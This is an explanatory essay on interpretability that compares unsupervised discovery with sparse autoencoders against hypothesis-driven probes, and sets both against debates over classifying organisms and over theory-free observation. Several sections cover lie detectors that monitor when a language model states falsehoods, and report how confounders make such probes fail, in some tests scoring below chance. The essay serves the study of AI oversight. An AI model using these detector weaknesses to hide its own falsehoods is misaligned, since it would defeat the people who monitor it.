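# Can Concept Discovery in AI Models Be Theory-Free, and Should It Be?

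## Two ways of finding concepts inside a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. An automatic training process sets the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work this out by examining what a model computes as it produces an answer. Much of their work is a search for concepts, which are patterns inside the model that stand for things such as French text or a famous bridge. The most important case for safety is a pattern that stands for a falsehood the model is stating as if it were true.

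*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a 29-author review, describes two approaches. One takes the network apart and then tries to determine what each part does. It usually relies on unsupervised discovery, in which an algorithm finds patterns without concept labels. The other, hypothesis-driven search, starts with a set of proposed concepts and looks for parts of the network that match them. Researchers define a concept in advance, build examples or tests from the definition, and look only for that concept.

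### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation often contains thousands of numbers, which can also be treated as the coordinates of an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

In image models, some numbers each track one thing, such as curves. This seems to be rare in language models, where many numbers track unrelated mixtures of things, so researchers look at directions in the space instead of single numbers. The best-known evidence for directions comes from systems older than today's chatbots, which turned words into lists of numbers. Taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave roughly the list for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

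In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) build on such findings by treating an activation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that token. They also argue that directions suit the way the network computes, because most of what a layer does is multiplication and addition. The next layer can therefore pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction, but would need more steps if it took some other form.

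A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. This definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three stricter ones: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit of its own. They wrote with the last in mind but declined to commit to it. The philosophers Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use the word both for the thing inside the model and for the thing in the world that it represents. Someone who finds a real direction but gets its meaning wrong has identified the first but not the second.

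Another problem is that a space of a thousand dimensions holds only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and the world surely has more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts by letting directions overlap. This causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three arrows of length 1 lie on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart, and each represents one feature. If the first feature has strength 2 and the others are absent, the activation is the first arrow at twice its length. Measuring how far the activation reaches along each arrow gives 2, −1 and −1. The negative numbers are interference, which occurs because the arrows are not at right angles. An operation called ReLU replaces negative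 numbers with zero, leaving 2, 0 and 0, the correct strengths of three features represented in two dimensions. But if all three features are equally strong, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero. It would also be zero with no feature present, so no method of reading the activation could tell the two cases apart.

Small networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained some to compress five features into two numbers and then recover the features. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

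It is still a hypothesis that large language models do the same. The experimenters chose the five features in their experiment, but nobody has a list of the features in a real model, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over. Finding units that respond to more than one feature doesn't settle the question either. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie at right angles and are both rotated 45 degrees from the units, each unit responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally true or only useful.

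### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis holds, someone who wants a model's features has to estimate more directions than the activation has numbers. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on a large store of activations from the first. For an activation x it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f + c

and training adjusts the tables of numbers W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b and c to make this quantity small:

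loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

Each entry of f is a latent. There are usually many more latents than numbers in x, and each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation x̂. The first term of the loss is the squared error between x and x̂. The second term penalizes the total size of the latents, with a weight λ that the researcher sets, and pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The reason for this penalty, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, is that a whole body of text may span a great many concepts while any one passage contains few.

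If the three arrows are the columns of W_dec and c is zero, the latent values (2, 0, 0) rebuild the activation in the example perfectly. So do the values (3, 1, 1), because equal amounts of all three arrows cancel. The squared error is zero in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two descriptions. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so it favors the first.

A latent is a unit of the SAE and may or may not match a feature of the model. Some designs drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest latents, for the same purpose.

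### Probes, steering and AUROC

Hypothesis-driven work mostly uses a simpler tool, the linear probe, which is a classifier trained on activations to predict a label the researcher has chosen. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes two common kinds. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a lie as σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation, w is a direction learned from labelled examples, b is an offset and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The other kind needs no fitting, because its direction is the average activation on deceptive answers minus the average on truthful ones. If the truthful average is (1, 0) and the deceptive average is (1, 2), the direction is (0, 2). A new activation of (3, 1.5) then scores 3, its dot product with that direction. The probe flags it as deceptive because the point halfway between the two averages scores only 2.

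A good probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, since probes can read many properties of the input even from untrained networks with random weights. A bad score doesn't prove that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues describe a case where two features are encoded in a single number with opposite signs. The best linear readout captures only half the variance of either feature, however rarely the two coincide, while a readout with a ReLU becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer.

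Steering instead tests whether a direction influences the model's behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it runs and watches for changes. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did this with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting chatbot mentioned the bridge in all its replies. Such a result shows that the direction can change the output, but not how the model uses it without intervention.

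Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a lie detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the detector separates the cases well but ranks them in the wrong order.

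### One question, two procedures

We can follow the question "does this model represent that it is lying?" through each procedure. Almost every step requires a person to make a decision (shown in italics).

In a hypothesis-driven search for lying, researchers first define a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a test of existing detectors, counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, even when the statement suits a character the model is playing. Other teams define lies differently. Researchers then choose training examples. To train their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues inserted true and false statements about the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and the symbols of chemical elements into conversations as the model's replies.

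Researchers then choose the *token* at which to read the activation. The team used the marker that ends the model's turn, because it is identical in every example. Researchers also choose the *layer*, which can strongly affect the results. Moustafa and colleagues moved a logistic probe from a fifth of the way up a model to two thirds. Its AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.84 on lies about the model's own identity, but fell from 0.64 to 0.31 on false answers to multiple-choice questions in harmful settings. Von Klinski's team used the earliest layer with the best score on held-out examples. For two older probes, that rule would have picked layers 4 and 5, so the team instead chose layers by performance on a role-play dataset, which gave layers 22 and 36.

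Fitting the probe is automatic, but interpreting it depends on how it is tested. Von Klinski and colleagues had models answer questions both as a helpful assistant and as characters who give false answers, such as a flat-earther. An earlier probe, which reads the activation while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", reached an AUROC of 0.901 on Llama 3.3 70B. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When both kinds of answer followed the same instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.328.

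A confounder is a property that accompanies the target concept in the training examples, so a probe can pick it up by mistake. Obedience is one example. To test for it, the team used questions where the right answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, several of them close to 0. The team's own probe, trained partly on examples in which the system prompt demanded wrong answers, scored 1. The team still expects it to have confounders that nobody has thought of yet.

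In unsupervised discovery, the researcher doesn't have to define a lie before training. The researcher chooses the text on which to collect activations, the layer, the number of latents and the weight of the penalty, and then training runs without labels. These choices affect which concepts are found. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format had them. Because the researcher sets the number of latents, it isn't a count of the model's concepts. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active. According to Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, the same SAE trained on the same data can also yield very different concepts from different random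 starting points.

The latents come without names, and there are far too many to read through, so researchers usually have a language model name them, following instructions that a person has written. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the language model ten documents in which the latent is active, with the activating tokens marked, and ten in which it is inactive, then asks for a description of what activates it. Researchers often check the description by having a language model look for the concept in other texts and measuring how well its labels agree with the latent's activity.

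Lying first comes up at this stage, when a person has to decide which latents count as representing it. A latent might respond to villains who lie in novels, to the word "fraud", to secrets, or to the model's own false statements. Sharkey and colleagues expect it to be hard to tell features that only recognise deception from mechanisms that produce it. Steering helps, but the obvious check is to see whether the latent is active when the model lies. This requires examples of the model lying, and therefore a definition of lying. If no suitable latent turns up, the reason may be the text, the number of latents, or a difference between the model's concepts and people's.

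Researchers can also combine the two procedures. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on the latents of an SAE and found that they detected lies about as well as probes trained on raw activations. The labels still determined which features the probes used, and the SAE only changed which features were available.

Peng and colleagues distinguish work in which the concept is an input from work in which it is an output. They use this distinction to explain a run of disappointing results for SAEs. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations. Each task started from a known concept. A probe can find only what someone thought to look for, and Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful when nobody can name the concept yet. For the question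 about lying, such a concept would be an unfamiliar kind of dishonesty for which nobody has built examples.

### Why biology is a useful comparison

From the 1960s to the 1980s, biologists argued over a similar choice. One school, phenetics, grouped organisms by overall similarity across many traits, without considering ancestry. Its rival, cladistics, grouped them by the branching order of descent, so it needed a theory about which similarities are evidence of ancestry. Like interpretability researchers now, both schools had many measurements and no natural labels, and their long argument showed where each position was weak. The comparison may fail in one important respect, because organisms have ancestors whether or not anybody classifies them, while Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that a neural network has one true decomposition.

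Both disputes involve two questions. The first is whether discovery can be theory-free, meaning that its results do not depend on prior assumptions about the subject. The SAE was given no label for lying, but people still chose its training text, size and penalty. The second is whether discovery should be theory-free even where it can be. Someone trying to detect lies might do better with an explicit assumption that others can criticize, as von Klinski's team criticized the earlier probes, than with assumptions hidden in an algorithm's settings.

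## What "theory-free" can mean

In *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008), the editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that the scientific method was obsolete because, with enough data, scientists could stop proposing hypotheses and let statistical algorithms find the patterns. "Correlation is enough," Anderson wrote. One example was Google, which ranked web pages by counting links, without a theory of what makes a page good. Another was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air in bulk and found thousands of unknown species without learning what they looked like or how they lived.

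Few scientists would go that far, but a milder version is common. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025), a philosopher's critique of the idea, cites a 2019 report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. According to the report, the standard way to use machine learning in science is to look for hidden patterns in a large data set while ignoring where the data came from and what scientists already know about the system.

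### Five claims in one phrase

People who call a method theory-free may mean any of five things, and a method can satisfy one of them and fail another.

"Theory-free" can mean that a method uses *no labels*, so nobody supplies right answers with the training data. Sparse autoencoders are an example. But a search without labels can still start from a firm hypothesis. Suppose a biologist expects a tissue sample to contain two types of cell and sets a clustering program to sort the cells into two groups. The program will return two groups however many types the tissue contains.

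"Theory-free" can mean that the search involves *no hypothesis about the subject*. The choice of data, settings and objective must then not depend on any expectation about what is there. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch thinks machine learning partly meets this condition. According to *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024), he holds that researchers need theory to decide which quantities are relevant to their question, but need not assume anything about how those quantities depend on one another. A neural network that learns to predict psychiatric diagnoses from brain scans fits this description, since nobody specifies which parts of the brain matter. It does need the diagnoses as labels, though.

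A stronger claim is that there are *no assumptions in the algorithm*, meaning that it isn't biased toward any pattern before it receives data. A lookup table comes close, but it only stores labelled examples and gives an answer when one of them turns up again, so it depends entirely on labels and is useless for new cases. Any algorithm that generalizes beyond its examples must be biased toward some generalizations over others. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is biased toward descriptions with few active latents.

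"Theory-free" can also mean *no theory in naming the results*, which would require results whose meaning is plain without background knowledge. Venter's search does not meet this standard, although it began with no list of the organisms it would find. For each organism, Venter had only what Anderson calls "a statistical blip", a DNA sequence unlike any other in the database. Calling the blip a new species requires a theory about how much sequences vary within and between species. Naming latents raises the same difficulty. Williams and colleagues ask what makes an internal pattern stand for cats and not for dogs or cat-shaped things. It might be the inputs that activate the pattern or the outputs it helps to produce, and a researcher who goes by inputs may choose a different name from one who goes by outputs. A linear probe avoids the problem only because the researcher names the concept before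 training, and so starts with a hypothesis and labels.

The remaining claim is that *checking the results requires no theory*. This is true if someone who knows nothing about the subject could run the test. Anyone can count how many diagnoses a network gets right on new scans, even though the diagnoses themselves came from psychiatry. Anyone can also measure how accurately a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations, even though the algorithm builds in assumptions. But a low error doesn't show that a particular latent stands for lying, and testing that requires a definition of lying.

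### Observation, discovery and justification

Philosophers were arguing about theory-free observation long before machine learning. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the same dawn. Brahe, who believed the sun circles the earth, sees the sun climb. Kepler, who believed the earth turns, sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun. The same light reaches both men's eyes, but Hanson argued that what they see depends on what they already know and believe. Philosophers call such observation theory-laden.

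Thomas Kuhn made a similar argument about whole scientific communities in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In the 1770s the chemist Joseph Priestley collected a gas and took it to be ordinary air with a substance called phlogiston removed. Antoine Lavoisier studied the same gas and came to see it as a distinct substance, oxygen.

A theory can influence what scientists measure without determining the results. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, gives an example. Toxicologists had traditionally found that the harm a substance does is roughly proportional to the mass of the dose. They measured very small particles with that idea in mind and got results that contradicted it. A smaller mass could do as much harm, or more, if its total surface area was larger. Similarly, a researcher's choice of layer and training text limits what a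 sparse autoencoder can find but doesn't determine what it will find.

Another old distinction, which Hans Reichenbach put in its usual form in 1938, is between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. That may explain how he got the idea, but other chemists accepted it because it accounted for the number of compounds they could make from benzene. By this reasoning, a concept isn't more credible because an algorithm found it without labels, or less credible because a researcher guessed it in advance. Either way, someone has to test whether the model uses it.

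The test also needs examples that weren't used in the discovery. Suppose 12 million latents are all meaningless, and each has an even chance of being active on any given answer. The chance that a particular latent is active on all of ten lies and none of ten honest answers is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so about 11 of the latents would pass as perfect lie detectors by luck. Real latents are active much less often, so fewer would pass, but a researcher would still need new examples to identify those that did.

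### Experiments with no hypothesis to test

*Entering New Fields* (Steinle, 1997) describes experiments that aren't driven by a specific theory. Scientists typically run them when they have no theory of the subject, or even no suitable concepts for it. Many of Steinle's cases come from early research on electricity and magnetism. In Elliott's summary, the experimenters systematically vary the conditions and look for regularities of the form "if this, then that". They often have to revise their concepts or invent new ones to state these regularities. They may also try to reduce the experiment to the conditions that the effect requires.

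This kind of work can produce new concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that people will agree on them. In a later book, Steinle compares André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday. Both followed up Hans Christian Ørsted's 1820 discovery that electricity and magnetism interact, but they arrived at incompatible theories.

Richard Burian found a similar way of working in the biologist Jean Brachet's research on nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA. According to Elliott, Brachet's group disturbed cells' normal operations and looked for correlations between when and where nucleic acids were present and how the cells later changed. In *On microRNA and the Need for Exploratory Experimentation in Post-Genomic Molecular Biology*, Burian (2008) argues that biologists still need such experiments because the networks that regulate genes are extremely complex. Those networks are also products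 of historical accident, so general principles are a poor guide to what they contain.

Exploratory experiments can still draw heavily on theory. Elliott uses the philosopher Laura Franklin's distinction between background theory and the local theory that an experiment is designed to test. Biologists looking for genes that regulate the cell cycle in yeast examined vast numbers of genes at once, with no hypothesis about any particular one, but they relied on a great deal of knowledge about the cell cycle and the role of genes in it.

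Unsupervised discovery in language models is exploratory in Franklin's sense. Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder need no local hypothesis about lying, but they have a background theory, the superposition hypothesis. Their method is more passive than Ampère's or Faraday's, because the autoencoder only sorts activations they have already recorded. Steering with one latent after another is closer to the experimentation Steinle describes.

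### Andrews's argument

Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to cover any knowledge of a field or prior conception of the thing under study. The "theory-free ideal" is the view that scientists should minimize or even eliminate it. Andrews has no quarrel with the more modest rule that scientists shouldn't let their theories decide the answer in advance. The argument against the ideal runs roughly as follows:

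1. Induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, requires assumptions that go beyond the observations. Andrews takes this from David Hume. However many times the sun has risen, the record alone doesn't prove that it will rise tomorrow. Even to count the sunrises as repetitions of one event, a person needs a concept of sunrise.
2. Machine learning is a form of induction, because an algorithm extracts a pattern from training examples and extends it to new ones.
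3. Machine learning therefore requires assumptions beyond its data, whether or not anyone states them.
4. In science, some of these assumptions concern the subject itself. The numbers in a data set refer to proteins or cells only because people decided what to measure and how to interpret it.
5. Researchers who ignore or suppress their assumptions do worse science. They mistake quirks of the method for structure in the world, and their own arbitrary choices for discoveries.

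Mathematics offers some support for the third step. Suppose mushrooms differ only in cap color (red or brown) and in whether they have a ring, which makes four kinds. Three kinds have turned out to be safe. If every way of assigning "safe" and "poisonous" to the four kinds is equally likely, these results don't help predict the fourth, and any rule will be right half the time. The rule "similar mushrooms are equally safe" does better only if similar mushrooms do tend to be equally safe. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems (1996) generalize this result. Averaged over all possible worlds, no learning algorithm does better than any other on cases outside its training data. Andrews acknowledges that the philosophical implications are disputed.

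However, the theorems do not establish the fourth step. An algorithm could need general assumptions, such as "similar things behave alike," without needing a theory of mushrooms or any other assumptions from biology.

Two case studies support the final step. The first is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the folded shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. The work, which won a Nobel Prize, used theory at every stage. The designers supplied related sequences from many species, because when variants in distant parts of a protein tend to occur together, that is a clue that those parts touch when the protein folds. During training, they penalized shapes that violated the known geometry of chemical bonds. They tested the system's predictions against structures that scientists had worked out by experiment.

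Andrews contrasts this with a popular way of studying gene activity in single cells. A data set can cover thousands of genes in millions of cells. Researchers compress it to tens of dimensions with one method, then to two with t-SNE or UMAP, and look for groups of cells on the plot. The procedure needs no labels, and its users present it as free of human bias. In 2021 the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried it with UMAP on a shape whose structure they already knew. The plot obscured the real structure and showed groups that didn't exist. They noted that a better plot would require an explicit assumption about how to measure the distance between cells, and they recommended analyses that start from a hypothesis.

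The cases Andrews contrasts differ in more than theory. AlphaFold's designers had more theory, but they also had a large collection of known structures for training and testing. Reducing so many dimensions to two loses a great deal of information, however much theory the researchers have. Andrews does mention a similar failure in neuroscience, where compression methods failed to recover even basic features in cases with known answers. This is evidence against trusting such methods without testing them, but weaker evidence that a lack of theory caused the failure.

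### The reply: building a model without domain theory

In the August 2025 version of their paper, Termine and colleagues dispute the view that theory is unavoidable at every stage. They also object that Andrews shifts between claiming that machine learning must use theory and that it should. They define theory more narrowly, as the laws, models, background assumptions and vocabulary of the scientific field in which people apply a machine-learning model. This definition excludes ideas from statistics. They separate building a model from using it, and call a step in building it "theory-indifferent" if people can carry it out without referring to the field's theory.

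Their main evidence is how easily models move between fields. The standard equations for an epidemic divide people into those who can catch the disease, those who have it and those who can no longer get it. Writing these equations requires knowing how infections spread. Economists have borrowed them to study financial risk, but first they had to assume that risk spreads much as disease does. An engineer with a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans can retrain it to detect arthritis in knee scans without assuming that the two diseases are alike, though the engineer may have to adjust a few settings to suit the new images.

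Theory used to come in when researchers chose what to measure. In psychiatric research, for example, they extracted cortical thickness from each brain scan because they knew it was relevant to certain disorders. Newer networks learn features directly from the pixels. Termine and colleagues accept that AlphaFold's design is full of theory, but say this shows only that models can use theory, not that accurate models require it. However, the existence of accurate models built without theory doesn't show that anyone could have built AlphaFold that way.

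The reply also depends on where building a model begins. Termine and colleagues leave out the collection and preparation of data, partly because different people usually do that work. Yet the Alzheimer's network could not have been trained without doctors' diagnoses. Termine and colleagues concede that theory passes from the data into the finished model, and call this "theory-infection". In the abstract of the version published in *Synthese* in February 2026, they acknowledge that the model remains theory-laden "in a weak sense".

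Both sides reject Anderson's claim. They agree that scientists need knowledge of the subject to use a model's results, that theory has already shaped the data, and that algorithms come with assumptions. They disagree about whether building the model also requires theory of the subject. Termine and colleagues conclude that philosophers should spend less time showing how machine learning is theory-laden and more time asking whether it should be. Andrews's case studies already bear on that question, because they concern whether theory improves the results.

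Whether training a sparse autoencoder is theory-indifferent depends on what counts as the subject. It is theory-indifferent if the subject is deception, but this is harder to argue if the subject is the language model, because the superposition hypothesis is itself a theory of such models.

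## Classifying organisms by overall similarity

In *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963), the statistician and entomologist Robert Sokal and the microbiologist Peter Sneath argued for phenetics. They proposed that taxonomists, the biologists who name and group organisms, should record as many traits as possible, calculate how similar the organisms are overall, and group the most similar ones together. According to *How Phenograms and Cladograms Became Molecular Phylogenetic Trees* (Kranke, 2024), they also wanted to use numerical methods to work out ancestry, but as a separate task.

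### Why leave ancestry out?

The established school was evolutionary taxonomy, whose best-known members were the zoologists Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson. They started from hypotheses about descent and gave more weight to the characters they thought most informative. Sokal and Sneath objected that nobody knew the ancestry of most organisms. Bacteria, which Sneath studied, have left very few useful fossils. The weighting also depended on experience that specialists could not fully explain, so two experts could classify the same beetles differently and have no agreed way to decide between the classifications.

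They also thought the reasoning was circular. Suppose a taxonomist believes that two families of beetles share a recent common ancestor. The taxonomist therefore gives more weight to the antennae, which are alike in both families, than to the wing veins, which differ. The resulting classification puts the families together. Anyone who then cites it as evidence of a recent common ancestor has assumed the conclusion. Sokal and Sneath wanted biologists to classify organisms before drawing conclusions about their ancestry, so that the classification could serve as independent evidence about evolution.

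The philosopher David Hull answered this charge in 1967. A biologist can start with a rough hypothesis about descent, use it to choose characters, and revise it when other characters conflict with it. This is circular only if the biologist dismisses every conflicting character for conflicting with the hypothesis. Hull showed that evolutionary taxonomists could avoid circular reasoning, though not that they always did.

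Sokal and Sneath needed a standard other than ancestry for deciding which groups are right, and they adopted one that the botanist John Gilmour had put forward in the late 1930s. Gilmour argued that people classify things for a purpose, and that a classification is more natural the more purposes it serves. Sorting garden plants by flower color helps someone plan a flower bed but has few other uses. Knowing that a plant is a grass lets a person predict the shape of its leaves, the structure of its flowers and how its pollen travels. Naturalness in this sense is a matter of degree and doesn't require common descent.

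Gilmour's idea also gave Sokal and Sneath a reason to weight all characters equally. If taxonomists don't know what people will use a classification for, they have no reason to favor the characters that matter for one particular use.

### From specimens to a tree

The procedure has four steps. Taxonomists first choose the things to classify, which Sokal and Sneath called operational taxonomic units. A unit might be a single specimen, a strain of bacteria or a named species. Kranke explains that Sokal and Sneath chose the term to avoid the evolutionary associations of words like "species".

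Next, taxonomists score each unit on many characters. Sokal and Sneath wanted characters that could not be divided further within the study, and wanted to leave out any that follow logically from others. For instance, a shell's circumference adds no information once its radius is recorded. Each remaining character counts equally. In a 1970 study that Kranke describes, Gary Schnell classified gulls using 51 skeletal measurements.

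The third step is to calculate the similarity of every pair of organisms. For yes/no characters, the simple matching coefficient is the share of characters on which two organisms agree, whether both have the character or both lack it. The Jaccard coefficient ignores characters that both lack and divides the number that both have by the number that at least one has.

Suppose there are ten characters. Organism X has characters 1 and 2, Y has only character 7, and Z has characters 1 to 6.

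| Pair | Both have | Only one has | Neither has | Simple matching | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X–Y | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| X–Z | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Y–Z | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The last step is clustering. Schnell used a common method called UPGMA, which joins the most similar pair and then treats it as a single unit. That unit's similarity to anything else is the average of its members' similarities. The process repeats until everything is joined. With simple matching, X and Y join first at 0.7, and Z joins them at 0.45, the average of 0.6 and 0.3. With Jaccard, X and Z join first and Y joins last. The resulting tree diagram, called a phenogram, shows degrees of similarity and was not meant to show descent.

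The clustering method can change the tree too. For example, four animals might differ only in length, at 10, 11, 12.1 and 13.3 centimeters. Average linkage, the rule used in UPGMA, pairs the two shorter animals with each other and does the same with the two longer ones. Single linkage, another standard rule, measures the distance to a group's nearest member. It joins the two shortest animals, then adds the third and then the fourth. Both methods return a tree even though the lengths rise almost evenly, with no obvious groups.

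### Which formula is right?

An organism's nearest neighbor depends on whether shared absences count as similarity, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. Two wingless insects may be alike in an important way, especially if most of their relatives can fly. But a whale and a worm both lack feathers, petals and antlers, and a taxonomist could extend that list indefinitely. Sneath's early work on bacteria left shared absences out, so even the founders of phenetics didn't always count similarity the same way.

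Jaccard also depends on how the taxonomist words the characters. If the taxonomist records what each organism lacks instead of what it has, every "yes" in the example becomes a "no" and every "no" becomes a "yes". The organisms haven't changed, but Jaccard now gives 0.7 for X–Y and 0.5 for X–Z, so X's nearest neighbor is Y. This change doesn't affect simple matching, but both measures depend on how finely the taxonomist divides the characters. Suppose character 7 is a spotted wing, and another taxonomist records the spot's color, shape and position as three characters, all of which Y has and the others lack. Simple matching then gives 0.58 for X–Y and 0.67 for X–Z. Equal weighting doesn't remove the taxonomist's judgement about importance, because a part of the body has more influence if the taxonomist divides it into more characters.

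The problem was practical as well as theoretical. Wallace and Boulton (1968) complained in *An Information Measure for Classification* that the similarity measures then in use gave significantly different results.

Gilmour's standard offers one way to choose. The statistician John Gower later proposed judging a classification by how many characters a person could predict correctly from the groups. If X and Y form one group and Z another, someone who predicts the most common state in each group gets 27 of the 30 entries right, because X and Y differ on three characters. Grouping X with Z gives 26, so the simple matching result is slightly better by this test. But the test counts a correct "no" as much as a correct "yes". If the characters are chemical compounds and a chemist wants to find new sources of compound 1, it is more useful to know that X resembles Z. A researcher can therefore use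 the standard to choose a formula only after deciding which predictions are worth making.

### The ugly duckling theorem

In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem that generalizes the problem. If all possible predicates (descriptions that are either true or false of a thing) count equally, any two different things are exactly as similar as any other two. Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story "The Ugly Duckling", because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

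Three birds are enough to show how it works. One white swan is on the left bank of a river. A second white swan and a grey duckling are on the right bank. Each predicate picks out some set of these birds, and three birds form eight sets, counting the empty one. If we treat predicates that pick out the same birds as one predicate, there are eight in all:

| Predicate | Left swan | Right swan | Duckling |
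|---|---|---|---|
| White and not white | no | no | no |
| White and on the left | yes | no | no |
| White and on the right | no | yes | no |
| Grey | no | no | yes |
| White | yes | yes | no |
| On the right | no | yes | yes |
| On the left or grey | yes | no | yes |
| White or grey | yes | yes | yes |

Every pair of birds shares exactly two predicates. The two swans share "white" and "white or grey". The right-hand swan and the duckling share "on the right" and "white or grey". The left-hand swan and the duckling share "on the left or grey" and "white or grey".

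The general proof follows the same pattern. If there are n complete descriptions that a thing could satisfy, each predicate corresponds to a subset of them, so there are 2ⁿ predicates. Two things with different descriptions share the predicates whose subsets include both descriptions, and there are 2ⁿ⁻² of these. Another 2ⁿ⁻² are true of only the first thing, and another 2ⁿ⁻² are true of only the second. Any two such things therefore share a third of the predicates that are true of at least one of them.

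Nobody believes that all pairs of birds are equally similar, so something in the argument must be wrong. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, separates the argument into three premises: the theorem, the claim that every possible predicate corresponds to a property, and the claim that similarity depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they don't. The theorem needs extra assumptions when there are infinitely many predicates, but rejecting them doesn't solve the problem, which already arises with three birds.

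The second premise looks easier to reject, because "on the left or grey" seems like a trick of language and not a real property of birds. Rejecting it requires a principled way to cut down the list of predicates, and Blumson shows that several fail, without claiming that every possible restriction does. Removing predicates that are true of nothing leaves every pair of birds with two predicates in common. Keeping only the complete descriptions means that no two birds share anything, so every pair has a similarity of zero. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties formed with "and" but rejected those formed with "or". However, "white" is logically equivalent to "white, or white and on the right". When Blumson follows Armstrong's rules through, each thing ends up with at most one property, and the similarity of any two different things is again zero.

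Blumson instead rejects the third premise and argues that some properties should count for more than others. Suppose that "white" has a weight of 3 in the example and every other predicate has a weight of 1. We can measure how similar two birds are by dividing the weight of the predicates they share by the total weight of the predicates true of either. The two swans then score 0.5, and each swan scores 0.25 with the duckling. The swans are more similar to each other, as expected, but only because someone decided that color matters more than position. A person studying how disease spreads along the river might give position more weight than color.

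X, Y and Z do differ in similarity once a taxonomist has listed ten characters, so the theorem doesn't show that phenetic calculations are wrong. But the list is a set of weights, with 1 for each character on it and 0 for every other predicate. Sokal and Sneath gave equal weight only to the characters they had already selected. A taxonomist could select characters without a theory of evolution, for example by recording whatever is easy to see. The theorem therefore has the same limit as the "no free lunch" theorems.

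### Goodman's objection

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) used a version of this counting argument against the idea of similarity in general. Goodman argued that calling two things similar is incomplete, like saying that something is "to the left of", until the speaker adds in what respect they are similar. But if the speaker says that they are similar in being red, the word "similar" adds nothing, because the sentence means only that both are red.

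Comparing degrees of similarity requires a judgement about which respects matter most, and Goodman thought such judgements varied too much to support a fixed classification. At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and color, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about where each is going. In another example, two glasses hold clear liquid and a third holds red. The clear liquids look most alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye, so a thirsty person should group it with the plain water.

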